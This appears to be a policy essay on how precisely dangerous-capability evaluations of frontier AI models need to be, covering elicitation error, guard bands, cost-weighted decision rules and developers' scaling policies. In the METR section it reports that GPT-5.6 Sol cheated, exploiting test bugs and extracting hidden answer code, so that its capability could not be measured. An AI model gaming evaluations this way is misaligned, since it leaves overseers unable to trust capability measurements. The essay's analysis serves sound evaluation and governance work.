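Choosing the allowance is the difficult part. A tester could rerun a sample of tasks with a better scaffold, or fine-tune the model, and see how much the score rises. This measures how much the tester's own improvements helped, but someone else might do better. Barnett and Thiergart say there is no principled way to tell whether a tester has elicited the best performance possible. They conclude that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capability, and that more thorough testing alone can't solve this problem.

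Taken literally, this goes too far, because it would prevent a developer from clearing any model on test results, however weak the model seemed. Their GPT-4 Turbo example shows that an allowance of 15 points could be much too small, but it does not show that every test could be wrong by 66 points. Barnett and Thiergart also suggest that elicitation may become easier as developers train models to work with tools directly, although they call this very uncertain.

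Their position is more qualified when the threat is human misuse. The allowance then has to cover only what attackers could get out of the model. Testers may have an advantage over them if they can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training. This advantage is plausible against amateurs but less so against governments, and it mostly disappears if someone steals or publishes the weights.

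Premise 4, the bound on a rough test's error, is harder to defend for a threshold about autonomous action than for one about helping novices, because a model causing harm on its own initiative might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn the missing skills from information it encounters while working.

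### Why a high score settles more than a low one

Weak elicitation can hide an ability but can't create one, which is consistent with OpenAI's view that a test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. A developer can therefore place a model above a capability threshold by showing that it succeeds, without proving that the prompting was the best possible. Placing it below the threshold requires a low score and a reason to believe that better elicitation would not have raised it much.

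In the invented test, a model that succeeds 90% of the time is as far above the 50% threshold as the 10% model is below it. Thirteen tasks, with a pass mark of ten, are enough to show this, because concluding that a model is above the threshold needs no allowance for weak elicitation. Concluding that a model is below it does, and the allowance matters more near the threshold. About 265 tasks can show that a 60% model is above 50%, but no number can show that a 40% model is below 50% if the allowance is 15 points, because the allowance raises its score to 55%.

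Ruling out a capability threshold can take much more than tests with known answers, as OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 shows. Hacking challenges with known answers were part of the evidence that the models had reached the High cyber threshold. To rule out Critical, OpenAI had Sol spend days searching for vulnerabilities in widely used and well-defended software, including web browsers. Sol found promising memory errors and turned some into partial exploits, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

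OpenAI also looked at why Sol failed. Sol's main weakness was in judging which leads to pursue and how to develop them, rather than in how widely it searched. This explanation makes the rule-out more convincing, because if Sol had simply run out of time, a longer run might have changed the result. Even so, OpenAI presents the results as only a lower bound, and a month later it could not make the same rule-out for Astra.

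A high score can also be unreliable evidence. The model may have already seen the answers or cheated, or the test may be a poor substitute for the real threat.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) published an evaluation of Sol in June in which the result changed by more than a factor of 20 depending on how METR treated cheating. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time. A task's length is how long a human expert takes to do it. To estimate the time horizon, METR runs the model six times on each task, fits a logistic curve to its success rate at different task lengths, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

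METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
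|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The interval around 11.3 hours includes neither of the other estimates because it was calculated with cheating counted as failure. That rule may make the estimate too low, since a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success probably makes it too high. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating avoids both assumptions but leaves METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The first two rules therefore bound the error from cheating, much as the two refusal rules did for GPT-5.4, but the gap between their estimates is too wide to be useful. METR also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

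More tasks would solve only part of the problem. In January, METR (2026) expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a human at least eight hours. The upper end of the interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the point estimate. But METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. If those estimates are consistently too long, so is the time horizon, and adding tasks with estimated times would not fix it. A mistake in the statistical model had made the time horizons of recent models too long, and they fell by up to 20% when METR (2026) corrected it in March.

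METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. A model meets that threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months in a row, it speeds up AI development enough that a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024.

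METR based this judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research. The time horizon may have offered slight support. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* places the 11.3-hour estimate about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, but that comparison depends on the disputed scoring rule. The argument also assumes that the best existing models could not yet automate AI research.

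METR ruled out the capability mostly on evidence other than its time-horizon measurement, which was uncertain by a factor of more than 20. The case is therefore not good evidence that a distant threshold makes precision unnecessary. METR gives no time horizon at which AI research would become fully automated, so nobody can calculate the margin between Sol and that level. If the level were 1,000 hours, the usual scoring rule would put Sol well below it, but the interval for discarded attempts extends past 11,000 hours, and the third estimate has no upper limit. METR could not then have ruled out the capability on the time horizon alone.

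The case supports a looser version of the thesis, in which a developer can tolerate a failed test if other evidence shows that the threshold is far away. How safe that is depends on the other evidence. A comparison with existing models carries over any mistake in judging those models, and a long-term trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump. The benchmark scores are more direct, but they came from OpenAI, the company under evaluation, which also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR did not change its conclusions because of that review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

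OpenAI's own tests also suggest that the margin was large. OpenAI found that Sol had not reached even the lower High threshold for self-improvement, which corresponds to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. In one test, the models had to find 41 real bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and they solved only some of the difficult ones. If OpenAI was right about High, Sol was at least one level below Critical.

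### Whether "far" depends on the scale

Even with a perfect test, capability may have no natural unit. A test can rank models by capability, but it is much less clear what "twice as capable" would mean, or how a gain from 10% to 20% compares with one from 80% to 90%. If the scale is arbitrary, a model might be far from a threshold on one scale and close to it on another.

METR's measure shows why this matters. With the invented threshold of 1,000 hours, a model at 11.3 hours has covered only about 1% of the distance if the tester counts in hours. But METR (2026) noted in January that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. At that rate, the remaining 88-fold increase would take less than two years. (The same post, by a main author of the original time-horizon paper, warns that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.)

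A simpler example comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Sol before release. In a simulated 23-step attack on a company network, Sol failed to complete the attack in any of 10 attempts, but it reached step 21 in three of them. Reaching step 21 suggests that Sol was close to completing the attack, although its score of 0% suggests that it was far from doing so.

One reply is to state the distance to the threshold as a multiple of the error. Whether the error could move the result across the threshold does not change if the tester stretches or compresses the scale while keeping the values in the same order, because the threshold and both ends of the confidence interval move together. For example, 1,000 hours is above the interval from 5 to 40 hours whether the tester plots hours or their logarithms.

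This works only if the tester also converts the allowance for systematic error, because the same improvement in elicitation adds a different number of points at different scores. On the logistic curve, an improvement that takes a model from 10% to 25% would take a 40% model to about 67%, a gain of about 27 points rather than 15. A tester who measures the effect on a weak model and applies it in points to a stronger one could set the allowance much too low. Premise 3, that margin and error fit on one scale, holds if the tester measures the effect near the score in question or converts it properly. But conversion does not make the score correspond to the real threat, so the doubts about substitute tests remain.

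Distance from a threshold can also be stated in levels of task difficulty. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risk, proposes grouping tasks by difficulty and plotting the model's success rate at each level. The tester chooses a minimum success rate in advance, such as 10%, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which its results fall below that rate. A developer could then report that a model is two levels below the decision threshold. Irregular acknowledges that reducing the curve to one number loses information, but considers this worthwhile because decisions often need a single number.

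Irregular's own results for Sol show how much information can be lost when success rates are converted into levels. On tasks that involve finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities, Sol's success rates were 11% on easy tasks, 12% on medium, 5% on hard and 0% on elite. GPT-5.5, the previous model, scored 6%, 6%, 4% and 0%. With a minimum of 10%, Sol reaches the medium level and GPT-5.5 doesn't reach even the easy level, although Sol solved only two more of the 44 easy tasks (five against three). The same minimum places Sol two levels below elite, but Sol attempted only nine elite tasks. Solving none of nine is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 30% by the Wilson interval, so the test can't show that Sol is below the 10% minimum even at the elite level.

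## What a wrong call costs and how wide a guard band to leave

Random and systematic error determine how often a test puts a model on the wrong side of its threshold. How hard a developer should work to prevent this depends on how much harm a wrong call does, and the fifth premise is that it does enough harm to be worth avoiding. A wrong call is either a missed crossing, where the developer releases a model above the threshold without safeguards, or a false alarm, where it adds safeguards to a model below the threshold. Suppose for now that both are equally harmful, that the developer clears every model scoring below 50%, and that elicitation is perfect.

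### Fixed and growing costs

The expected loss from a test is the cost of a wrong call multiplied by the chance of making one. If every wrong call costs a fixed amount $L$, then for a model at a distance $d$ from the threshold, on either side,

$$\text{expected loss} = L \times \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{SE}\right)$$

Even a very precise test misclassifies a model exactly at the threshold half the time, so the expected loss for that model is always half of $L$. Adding tasks only narrows the range of models for which the expected loss is high. With 100 tasks, the expected loss is above 5% of $L$ for any model within about 8 points of the threshold. With 400 tasks, that range shrinks to about 4 points.

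The cost might instead grow with distance, by an amount $k$ for each point between the model's true success rate and the threshold. Clearing a 51% model by mistake then costs $k$, and clearing a 60% model costs $10k$. Writing $x$ for the distance in standard errors,

$$\text{expected loss} = k \times d \times \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{SE}\right) = k \times SE \times x\,\Phi(-x)$$

At the threshold, a wrong call is likely but costs nothing. Far from the threshold, it would be expensive but almost never happens. The loss peaks in between, where the slope of $x\,\Phi(-x)$ is zero:

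$$\Phi(-x) - x\,\varphi(x) = 0$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve. The solution is $x \approx 0.75$, where $\Phi(-x)$ is about 0.226 and the product $x\,\Phi(-x)$ is about 0.17. The expected loss is therefore largest for a model about 0.75 standard errors from the threshold, where it is about $0.17 \times k \times SE$. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 points, so the largest expected loss is $0.85k$, for models at about 46% and 54%, which is less than the loss from misplacing a model one point from the threshold.

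The table compares a fixed cost of 10 units for a wrong call with a cost that grows by 1 unit per point of distance from the threshold. The two costs are equal for a model 10 points away.

| Distance from the threshold | Fixed cost, 100 tasks | Fixed cost, 400 tasks | Growing cost, 100 tasks | Growing cost, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 points | 3.4 | 2.1 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
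| 4 points | 2.1 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 10 points | 0.23 | under 0.001 | 0.23 | under 0.001 |
| 40 points | effectively zero | effectively zero | effectively zero | effectively zero |

In both cases a rough test is good enough for a model 40 points away. Close to the threshold, the two cases lead to different advice. If costs grow with distance, a developer can choose the size of a test without knowing the margin at all. Suppose it will accept an expected loss of half a unit for any model, wherever that model lies. Then $0.17 \times SE$ must be at most 0.5, which gives a standard error of about 2.9 points and a test of about 290 tasks. Settling which side the 48% model is on would take about 6,760 tasks, but most of that effort would go into preventing a mistake that costs 2 units. If costs are fixed, no number of tasks brings the worst expected loss below $L/2$. (Formal value-of-information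 analysis goes further and weighs the fall in expected loss against the price of the extra tasks.)

The figure of 290 tasks depends on good elicitation. If weak prompts lower every score by 15 points, a model whose true rate is 62% scores about 47% on average on 100 tasks, and the developer will probably clear it. The worst expected loss then rises from 0.85 units to about 8.7. Running 10,000 tasks raises it further, to about 13.7 units, because random error no longer gives such a model a chance of scoring above 50%. Making the loss grow with distance from the threshold shifts weight from small random errors to large systematic ones.

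### The EPA's gray region

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allows for mistakes that do little harm when it decides how many samples to take from a polluted site. In its *Guidance on Systematic Planning Using the Data Quality Objectives Process* (2006), a planning team starts from an action level, which is a decision threshold for a pollutant. The EPA expects mistakes to have more severe consequences as the true value moves away from that level. The team marks out a "gray region" on one side of the level, where the result is too close to call and a mistake does little harm, and deliberately tolerates a high rate of error there.

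In the EPA's worked example, the action level is an average of 100 parts per million (ppm) of a contaminant. The team presumes the level is acceptable unless the samples show otherwise. It judges that a mistake at 101 ppm would have minimal consequences for health or money, but that missing contamination at 120 ppm would raise the risk of harm to health. It therefore sets a gray region from 100 to 120 ppm, within which it doesn't limit the chance of missing contamination. It limits that chance to 10% at 120 ppm and 5% at 160 ppm.

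A narrower gray region requires more tasks. The 265-task test described earlier has a gray region from 40% to 50%. It limits the chance of a mistake to 5% at each end, but a model with a true score of 45% would get unnecessary safeguards about half the time. A test with 6,760 tasks would narrow the gray region to 2 points.

If the team presumes that the site is contaminated, the gray region lies below the action level instead of above it. In a second version of the example, it runs from 80 to 100 ppm, and the mistakes that the team tolerates there are unnecessary clean-ups. The EPA advises teams to choose the presumption by asking which mistake is worse near the action level. For a dangerous capability, the worse mistake is usually a missed crossing, so by this reasoning a developer should presume that a model is above the threshold until the test shows otherwise, which is already the presumption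 in the 265-task test.

This presumption can also make a rough test acceptable. The EPA describes a team that presumes a site is hazardous and would face only minor consequences if it wrongly kept that presumption. A moderate number of samples, a cheap field test and a few confirmatory analyses could be enough. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that would lose little by keeping safeguards it didn't need.

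The gray region is harder to use for AI because nobody has a curve that relates a model's test score to the harm the model would do. The EPA's team can say that 120 ppm is noticeably worse for health than 101 ppm, but an AI developer would largely have to guess the width of the region.

### Which case AI thresholds resemble

The best argument that mistakes get worse with distance from the threshold is that a sensible developer would put the threshold where the expected harm from releasing a model without safeguards equals the cost of adding them. At that point the two actions are equally good, so choosing the wrong one causes no loss, and the loss from a mistake grows from zero on either side.

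This can hold even if the danger appears suddenly, because expected harm still rises gradually when the developer doesn't know where the jump is. Suppose that a model does no harm below some success rate and 100 units of harm above it, and that the developer knows only that this rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60%. Safeguards cost 50 units. A 50% model has a 50% chance of being past the jump, so its expected harm is 50 units and the threshold belongs at 50%. A 52% model has a 60% chance of being past the jump. Clearing it without safeguards saves 50 units but adds 60 units of expected harm, for a net loss of 10. For a 51% model, the net loss is 5.

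The argument for fixed costs is that developers may not have balanced harm against cost in this way when they set the threshold. If the safeguards in the example cost only 5 units and the developer still puts the threshold at 50%, clearing a model at exactly 50% loses 45 units more than protecting it would. Most of the loss is then already present at the threshold, and only a small part grows with distance from it. The remedy is to lower the threshold to 41%, where the expected harm is also 5 units, because more precise testing would not correct a misplaced threshold.

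Some of the harm from a wrong call also depends very little on how far the model is past the threshold. A developer that releases a model without the safeguards it promised has broken its commitment, whether the model was at 51% or 70%. The EPA lists a loss of integrity among the consequences when someone later discovers that a site it left alone needed cleaning. A model that is barely over the threshold at release may also move further past it later. OpenAI expects better prompting methods and tools to draw more out of a model over time. If the weights are public, the developer can't correct the mistake.

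Growing costs seem the better description for misuse thresholds such as help for novices, where a slightly more helpful model enables slightly more people. They fit thresholds such as OpenAI's Critical level less well, because the harm could come from a single event and the policy's response is to halt development. A real threshold probably has both kinds of cost, with an expected loss of

$$(L + k\,d) \times \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{SE}\right)$$

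More testing can make the growing part of the loss as small as the developer likes, but a loss of $L/2$ remains at the threshold. The developer can reduce that only by changing the rule for clearing a model.

### Guard bands

Metrologists, who study measurement, change the rule by setting separate limits for the true value and the measured value. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), which reproduces an international guide called JCGM 106, defines a tolerance limit as a bound on the permitted true values and an acceptance limit as a bound on the measured values that pass. In the invented test, the tolerance limit is the 50% threshold, the acceptance limit is the cut-off, and the guard band is the gap between them.

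OIML calls a rule simple acceptance when its acceptance limit equals the tolerance limit. This rule clears a model at the threshold about half the time. Adding a guard band makes that mistake rarer but increases the number of rejected models that should pass.

To set the width, OIML uses the conformance probability, which is the probability that the item meets the requirement given its measurement. For an upper limit $T$, a measured value $y$ and a standard uncertainty $u$, it is

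$$p_c = \Phi\left(\frac{T - y}{u}\right)$$

This formula assumes normally distributed errors and little prior knowledge of the item being measured. With 100 tasks and a standard uncertainty of 5 points, a score of 48% gives a conformance probability of about 66%, and a score of 40% gives about 98%. A developer who clears a model only when this probability is at least 95% needs a score at least 1.645 standard errors below the threshold, which is about 41.8% with 100 tasks and about 45.9% with 400. With 100 tasks, the model can therefore solve at most 41. An exact binomial calculation shows that a model at the threshold would score that low 4.4% of the time.

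The next table shows how often each rule leads to a wrong call under the normal approximation. A wrong call is a false alarm for models below 50% and a missed crossing for models at or above 50%.

| True success rate | No guard band, 100 tasks | 95% guard band, 100 tasks | 95% guard band, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | effectively zero | effectively zero | effectively zero |
| 40% | 2% | 36% | under 1% |
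| 48% | 34% | 89% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 52% | 34% | 2% | under 1% |

A guard band can therefore compensate for lower precision. Both guarded tests clear a model at the threshold only 5% of the time, although one has a quarter as many tasks as the other. The smaller test produces far more false alarms: the 40% model gets unnecessary safeguards 36% of the time, compared with less than 1% on the larger test. The 48% model fails either test most of the time, and the guard band makes no difference for the 10% model.

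Under simple acceptance, an imprecise test helps dangerous models pass. A model with a true success rate of 55%, above the 50% threshold, has about a 31% chance of passing a 25-task test but only about a 2% chance of passing a 400-task test, so a developer that wants to release it benefits from running fewer tasks. With a 95% guard band, the same model passes the 25-task test less than 2% of the time. Imprecision now leads to more false alarms, which gives the developer a reason to test more carefully when a model is close to the threshold. A four-task test is too short to clear any model, because a model at the threshold fails all four tasks about 6% of the time, which is more than the 5% the guard band allows.

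Manufacturers that use guard bands also reject good parts. In one of OIML's examples, about 10% of the resistors a machine makes are out of tolerance. The supplier measures each one and applies a narrow guard band. Out of 100 resistors, 84 pass and only one of those is bad, but 7 of the 16 that fail are good. In another example, a maker of ball bearings wants no more than 0.1% of its output to be bad bearings that pass inspection. It lowers the acceptance limit for unwanted movement from 2 micrometers to about 1.7, and about 7.5% of its output is then good bearings that fail.

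These rates also depend on how many items lie near the limit. A factory can aim its machines at the middle of the permitted range, so that few parts come close to the limit. But an AI developer tries to make each model more capable than the last, so its models approach a capability threshold and one may well land near it.

The developer often has prior knowledge that the simple formula ignores. Suppose the trend from earlier models suggests that a new one should be at 55%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and it then scores 42% on 100 tasks. The formula gives a conformance probability of about 95%. Combining the score with the forecast by Bayes' theorem moves the best estimate to 44.6% and lowers the probability to about 89%. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the model was expected to score higher.

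OIML's method assumes that the tester has already corrected for every significant known systematic error. Someone testing an AI therefore has to add the elicitation allowance to the guard band, so the 15-point allowance used earlier lowers the cut-off for 100 tasks from 41.8% to 26.8%.

Calibration laboratories routinely use guard bands. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the body that accredits British laboratories, describes a typical band of about two standard uncertainties, which leaves a 2.5% risk of false acceptance at the acceptance limit. In the invented test, this would put the cut-off at about 40%. Some rules also add a "retest" verdict between pass and fail. UKAS also accepts simple acceptance if the laboratory first shows that its uncertainty is below an agreed maximum. This requires the same precision for every item, however far it is from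 the limit, and still leaves a 50% risk at the limit. A guard band fits much better with the idea that distance should set precision, because an item far from the limit can pass on a rough measurement.

The guard band can also go on the other side of the limit, which OIML calls guarded rejection. In its speeding-ticket example, the limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, so police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only at about 107 km/h or more. Applied to the invented test at 95%, guarded rejection would mean adding safeguards only when a model scores above 58.2%. A 55% model would then go without safeguards about three-quarters of the time. Guarded rejection is reasonable for speeding tickets because motorists deserve the benefit of the doubt, but it is a poor rule for a model that might help someone make a weapon.

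### How unequal costs widen the band

The 95% in these calculations is a convention, and a developer can replace it with a figure based on costs. Suppose a missed crossing costs $L_m$ and a false alarm costs $L_f$, both fixed. If the developer clears a model, its expected loss is $(1-p_c)L_m$. If it adds safeguards, its expected loss is $p_c L_f$. Clearing the model is the better choice when

$$p_c > \frac{L_m}{L_m + L_f}$$

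If missing a dangerous capability is as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the model needs a conformance probability of only 50%, so there is no guard band. If missing it is 19 times as bad, the required probability is 19/20, or 95%. Choosing a 95% guard band therefore implies a judgement that the first mistake is 19 times as bad as the second.

| Cost of a missed crossing relative to a false alarm | Conformance probability needed | Width of the band in standard errors | Cut-off with 100 tasks | Cut-off with 400 tasks |
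|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.84 | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| 19 | 95% | 1.645 | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 99 | 99% | 2.33 | 38.4% | 44.2% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 3.09 | 34.5% | 42.3% |

The band widens slowly as the ratio rises. Going from 19 to 999 multiplies the relative harm of a missed crossing by more than 50 but does not quite double the width. A developer therefore doesn't need an exact figure for the harm, which nobody has. Even at a ratio of 999, a 10% model passes a 100-task test easily. The table's widths at the highest ratios assume that the normal curve is accurate for very rare errors, which is doubtful for a short test.

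If the loss from a wrong call grows with the model's distance from the threshold, the band should be narrower, because most missed crossings would be small. Suppose each point of error is 19 times as bad for a missed crossing as for a false alarm. The developer then compares 19 times the average amount by which the model might exceed the threshold with the average amount by which it might fall short. These two expected losses are equal when the score is about 1.14 standard errors below the threshold. With 100 tasks, this gives a band of 5.7 points instead of 8.2 and a cut-off of about 44.3%.

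A developer that makes many decisions needs a wider guard band. The EPA advises teams to consider whether to limit the chance of making at least one wrong decision across all their sites. If a developer tests ten models that are exactly at the threshold, a 5% risk of wrongly clearing each one gives it a 40% chance of clearing at least one. To keep the overall risk at 5%, it could allow 0.5% for each model, which lowers the cut-off on 100 tasks to about 37.1%.

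All these widths depend on the losses from a wrong call, so somebody has to decide whose losses count. For manufacturing, *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis* (Phillips and Krystek, 2014) describes evaluating uncertainty as a technical activity but selecting a decision rule as a business decision. OIML calls the two risks consumer's risk and producer's risk, after the people who often bear the loss, and describes simple acceptance as a rule on which producer and consumer agree, explicitly or implicitly. An AI developer bears much of the loss from a false alarm, while the public bears most of the harm from a missed crossing without having agreed to the rule. A developer that counts only its own losses will choose too narrow a band. Developers can also leave the width vague, as Anthropic's policy does with the phrase "sufficiently far below". Both problems are reasons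 for regulators to require a guard band.

### The safety margin in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union asks for something close to one. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models that could pose large-scale risks, which the Act calls systemic risks. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting describe the Code as voluntary and say they wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

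A company that signs the Code sets tiers for these risks and says which safeguards it would need at each tier. Before putting a model on the market, it identifies and analyzes the risks, then decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the company compares each risk with its tiers, works out how far the safeguards reduce it, and then allows a safety margin before applying its criteria for acceptable risk. The margin has to reflect gaps or limitations in the evaluations and the possibility that someone will get around the safeguards. Because the company is required to leave this margin, it resembles a guard band more than the margin a tester measures between a score and a threshold.

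The allowance for gaps in evaluations serves the same purpose as the guard band and elicitation allowance in the invented test. A company that ran 100 tasks with mediocre prompts would have to leave more room than one that ran 400 tasks with good prompts. The Code's introductory principles come even closer to basing the rigor of an evaluation on the capability's distance from the threshold. Under these principles, companies will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A rough test could meet that condition if its result stays below the threshold after the company allows for everything the test might have missed.

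The allowance for failed safeguards goes beyond OIML's guard band, which covers only measurement uncertainty. It matters most for a model already over a capability threshold, because the company's case for release then rests on the safeguards. Suppose the company requires the safeguards to stop at least 90% of misuse attempts and tests them with 200 attempts. The guard band now lies above the limit, and at 95% confidence the safeguards have to stop about 93.5% of the attempts to pass. This margin covers only chance variation in which attempts the testers tried. The company also has to add an allowance for the systematic error that arises when attackers invent new methods.

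Companies define their own risk tiers and acceptance criteria, so a company could cancel out a wide safety margin by setting its tiers higher. Requiring a model to be 10 points below a threshold of 60% is no stricter than requiring it to be below 50%. The EU's AI Office therefore needs to check the tiers and the margin together. It can do so because the Code requires companies to describe and justify their tiers and criteria, and to give the Office an unredacted copy of the framework that contains them.

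## How developers' policies decide which models get deeper testing

Before the EU published its Code, companies had written their own rules for when a model needs thorough testing. Thorough tests are slow and expensive, so the rules reserve them for some models. If a model's distance from a threshold should determine how rigorously it is tested, companies should put the least effort into testing models far below a threshold and the most into testing those close to it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all do this to some extent, but they judge distance differently.

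### Anthropic's preliminary assessment

Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the safety policy of Claude's developer, Anthropic, took effect in May 2025. It sets two capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and two for AI research. The lower weapons threshold resembles OpenAI's High level for helping novices. All of Anthropic's models were then under the basic safeguards of the ASL-2 Standard, and a model over the lower weapons threshold would need the stricter ASL-3 Standard. Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks, so a model's distance from one could not be measured, and it promised ongoing assessments instead.

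These judgements could affect whether Anthropic continued development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

Anthropic starts with a preliminary assessment, which only establishes whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it tested comprehensively. A model qualifies if its effective compute has risen at least fourfold, judged by automated tests in the relevant fields, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and other elicitation methods have accumulated. If neither is true, Anthropic does no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, asks for it.

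Effective compute expresses a gain in performance as an equivalent increase in training computation. If a new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with four times the training computation, its effective compute is four times as high, whether the gain came from more computation or better algorithms. Anthropic says that how to track effective compute is an open research question. It measures elicitation gains in calendar time because it has no better metric for them.

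The two triggers are roughly consistent with each other. In a footnote on one of the AI research thresholds, Anthropic estimates that leading models gained about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, or about sixfold every six months. Of that sixfold gain, better post-training accounts for a factor of about 1.7, and computation and algorithms account for about 3.4, slightly less than the fourfold trigger.

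### Distance from the last model tested

Both triggers measure how far a model has moved since the last comprehensive assessment, not how close it is to the threshold. A developer whose last model was very weak at biology therefore has to test as often as one whose last model almost reached the threshold. If the gap is measured in effective compute, a model 64-fold below the threshold would need three fourfold increases to reach it. A model only twofold below would cross it halfway to its next comprehensive assessment if effective compute grew at a steady rate.

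The scheme can still work if each comprehensive assessment shows that the model is more than one step below the threshold, because a later model that has moved less than a step can't have crossed it. The preliminary assessment therefore depends on the accuracy of the comprehensive one before it.

In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic has to show that the model is unlikely to reach any relevant threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible post-training methods. This takes four kinds of work:

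- Anthropic identifies the most likely and most serious ways in which someone could use the model to do harm, and argues that it has not missed an important one.
- It runs tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, explains the results, and checks that they don't come from a flaw in the test.
- Its researchers try to draw out the dangerous ability with the resources a realistic attacker would have, on a version of the model without safety training.
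- It forecasts, informally, how much further training and elicitation will raise the scores before the next comprehensive round.

The last two requirements account for distance from the threshold. They serve the same purpose as the elicitation allowance in the invented test, but also cover improvements nobody has made yet. Anthropic includes a margin in case someone fine-tunes or steals the model in the months after testing, although it acknowledges that these effects are very difficult to estimate.

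Anthropic keeps the existing safeguards if it concludes that the model is "sufficiently below" the thresholds. To reach that conclusion, its staff must write a report arguing that the model is far enough below them, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to accept the argument. If they reject it, Anthropic acts as though the model had crossed the threshold, upgrading to the ASL-3 safeguards and running a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model doesn't need the next standard up.

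This puts the burden of proof where the EPA's reasoning would put it for a dangerous capability. The drawback, which Anthropic anticipated in a footnote, is that there may be a substantial period when the company can't show that its models are close to a threshold but can't rule it out either, and so adopts the stronger safeguards anyway. In the terms used earlier, these models have a large measured margin and an even larger allowance for error.

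Only one provision makes the schedule depend on a model's distance from the threshold. If a model is just below the threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer may limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step until the ASL-3 measures are ready. That is the right response to the twofold example above, but the policy does not require it.

Anthropic gives no figure for "sufficiently". An earlier version of the policy called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, but Anthropic dropped it in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. If the buffer was measured in effective compute, it equalled about six months of progress at the historical rate. The same revision lengthened the interval for elicitation gains from three months to six, so a model needed more room below the threshold,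 but the policy no longer specified how much. This left the two executives to decide the size of the buffer for each model.

### A cheaper test for a distant threshold

The lower of the two AI research thresholds applies to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A direct test would mean giving the model months of varied research work. Anthropic avoids this for weaker models by first testing for an earlier checkpoint, the ability to complete without help a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. If a model can't do that, Anthropic considers both thresholds ruled out.

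A rough test is enough here because the gap between the checkpoint and the threshold leaves room for error. Suppose the invented test, with its threshold at 50%, had a checkpoint at 25%. The developer gives each model 50 tasks and skips further testing if the model solves 12 or fewer. A model with a true rate of 30% is past the checkpoint but would miss further testing about 22% of the time. This does little harm, because the model is still 20 points below the threshold. A model at the threshold would miss further testing less than 0.02% of the time, or about 7% of the time if weak elicitation lowered its score by 15 points.

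The shortcut assumes that no model can cross the threshold without first passing the checkpoint. This is a safe assumption for full automation of a researcher's job, which includes software tasks of this length. It is less safe for the higher research threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. A model that was mediocre at long software tasks but exceptionally good at choosing experiments might conceivably speed up research a great deal.

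A checkpoint also stops being useful once models pass it. Anthropic planned to have met or nearly met the ASL-3 security standard by then, and would then start testing for the full threshold.

### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks the company's existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, and major changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights. But a model that OpenAI distills or fine-tunes from one already found to be below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly.

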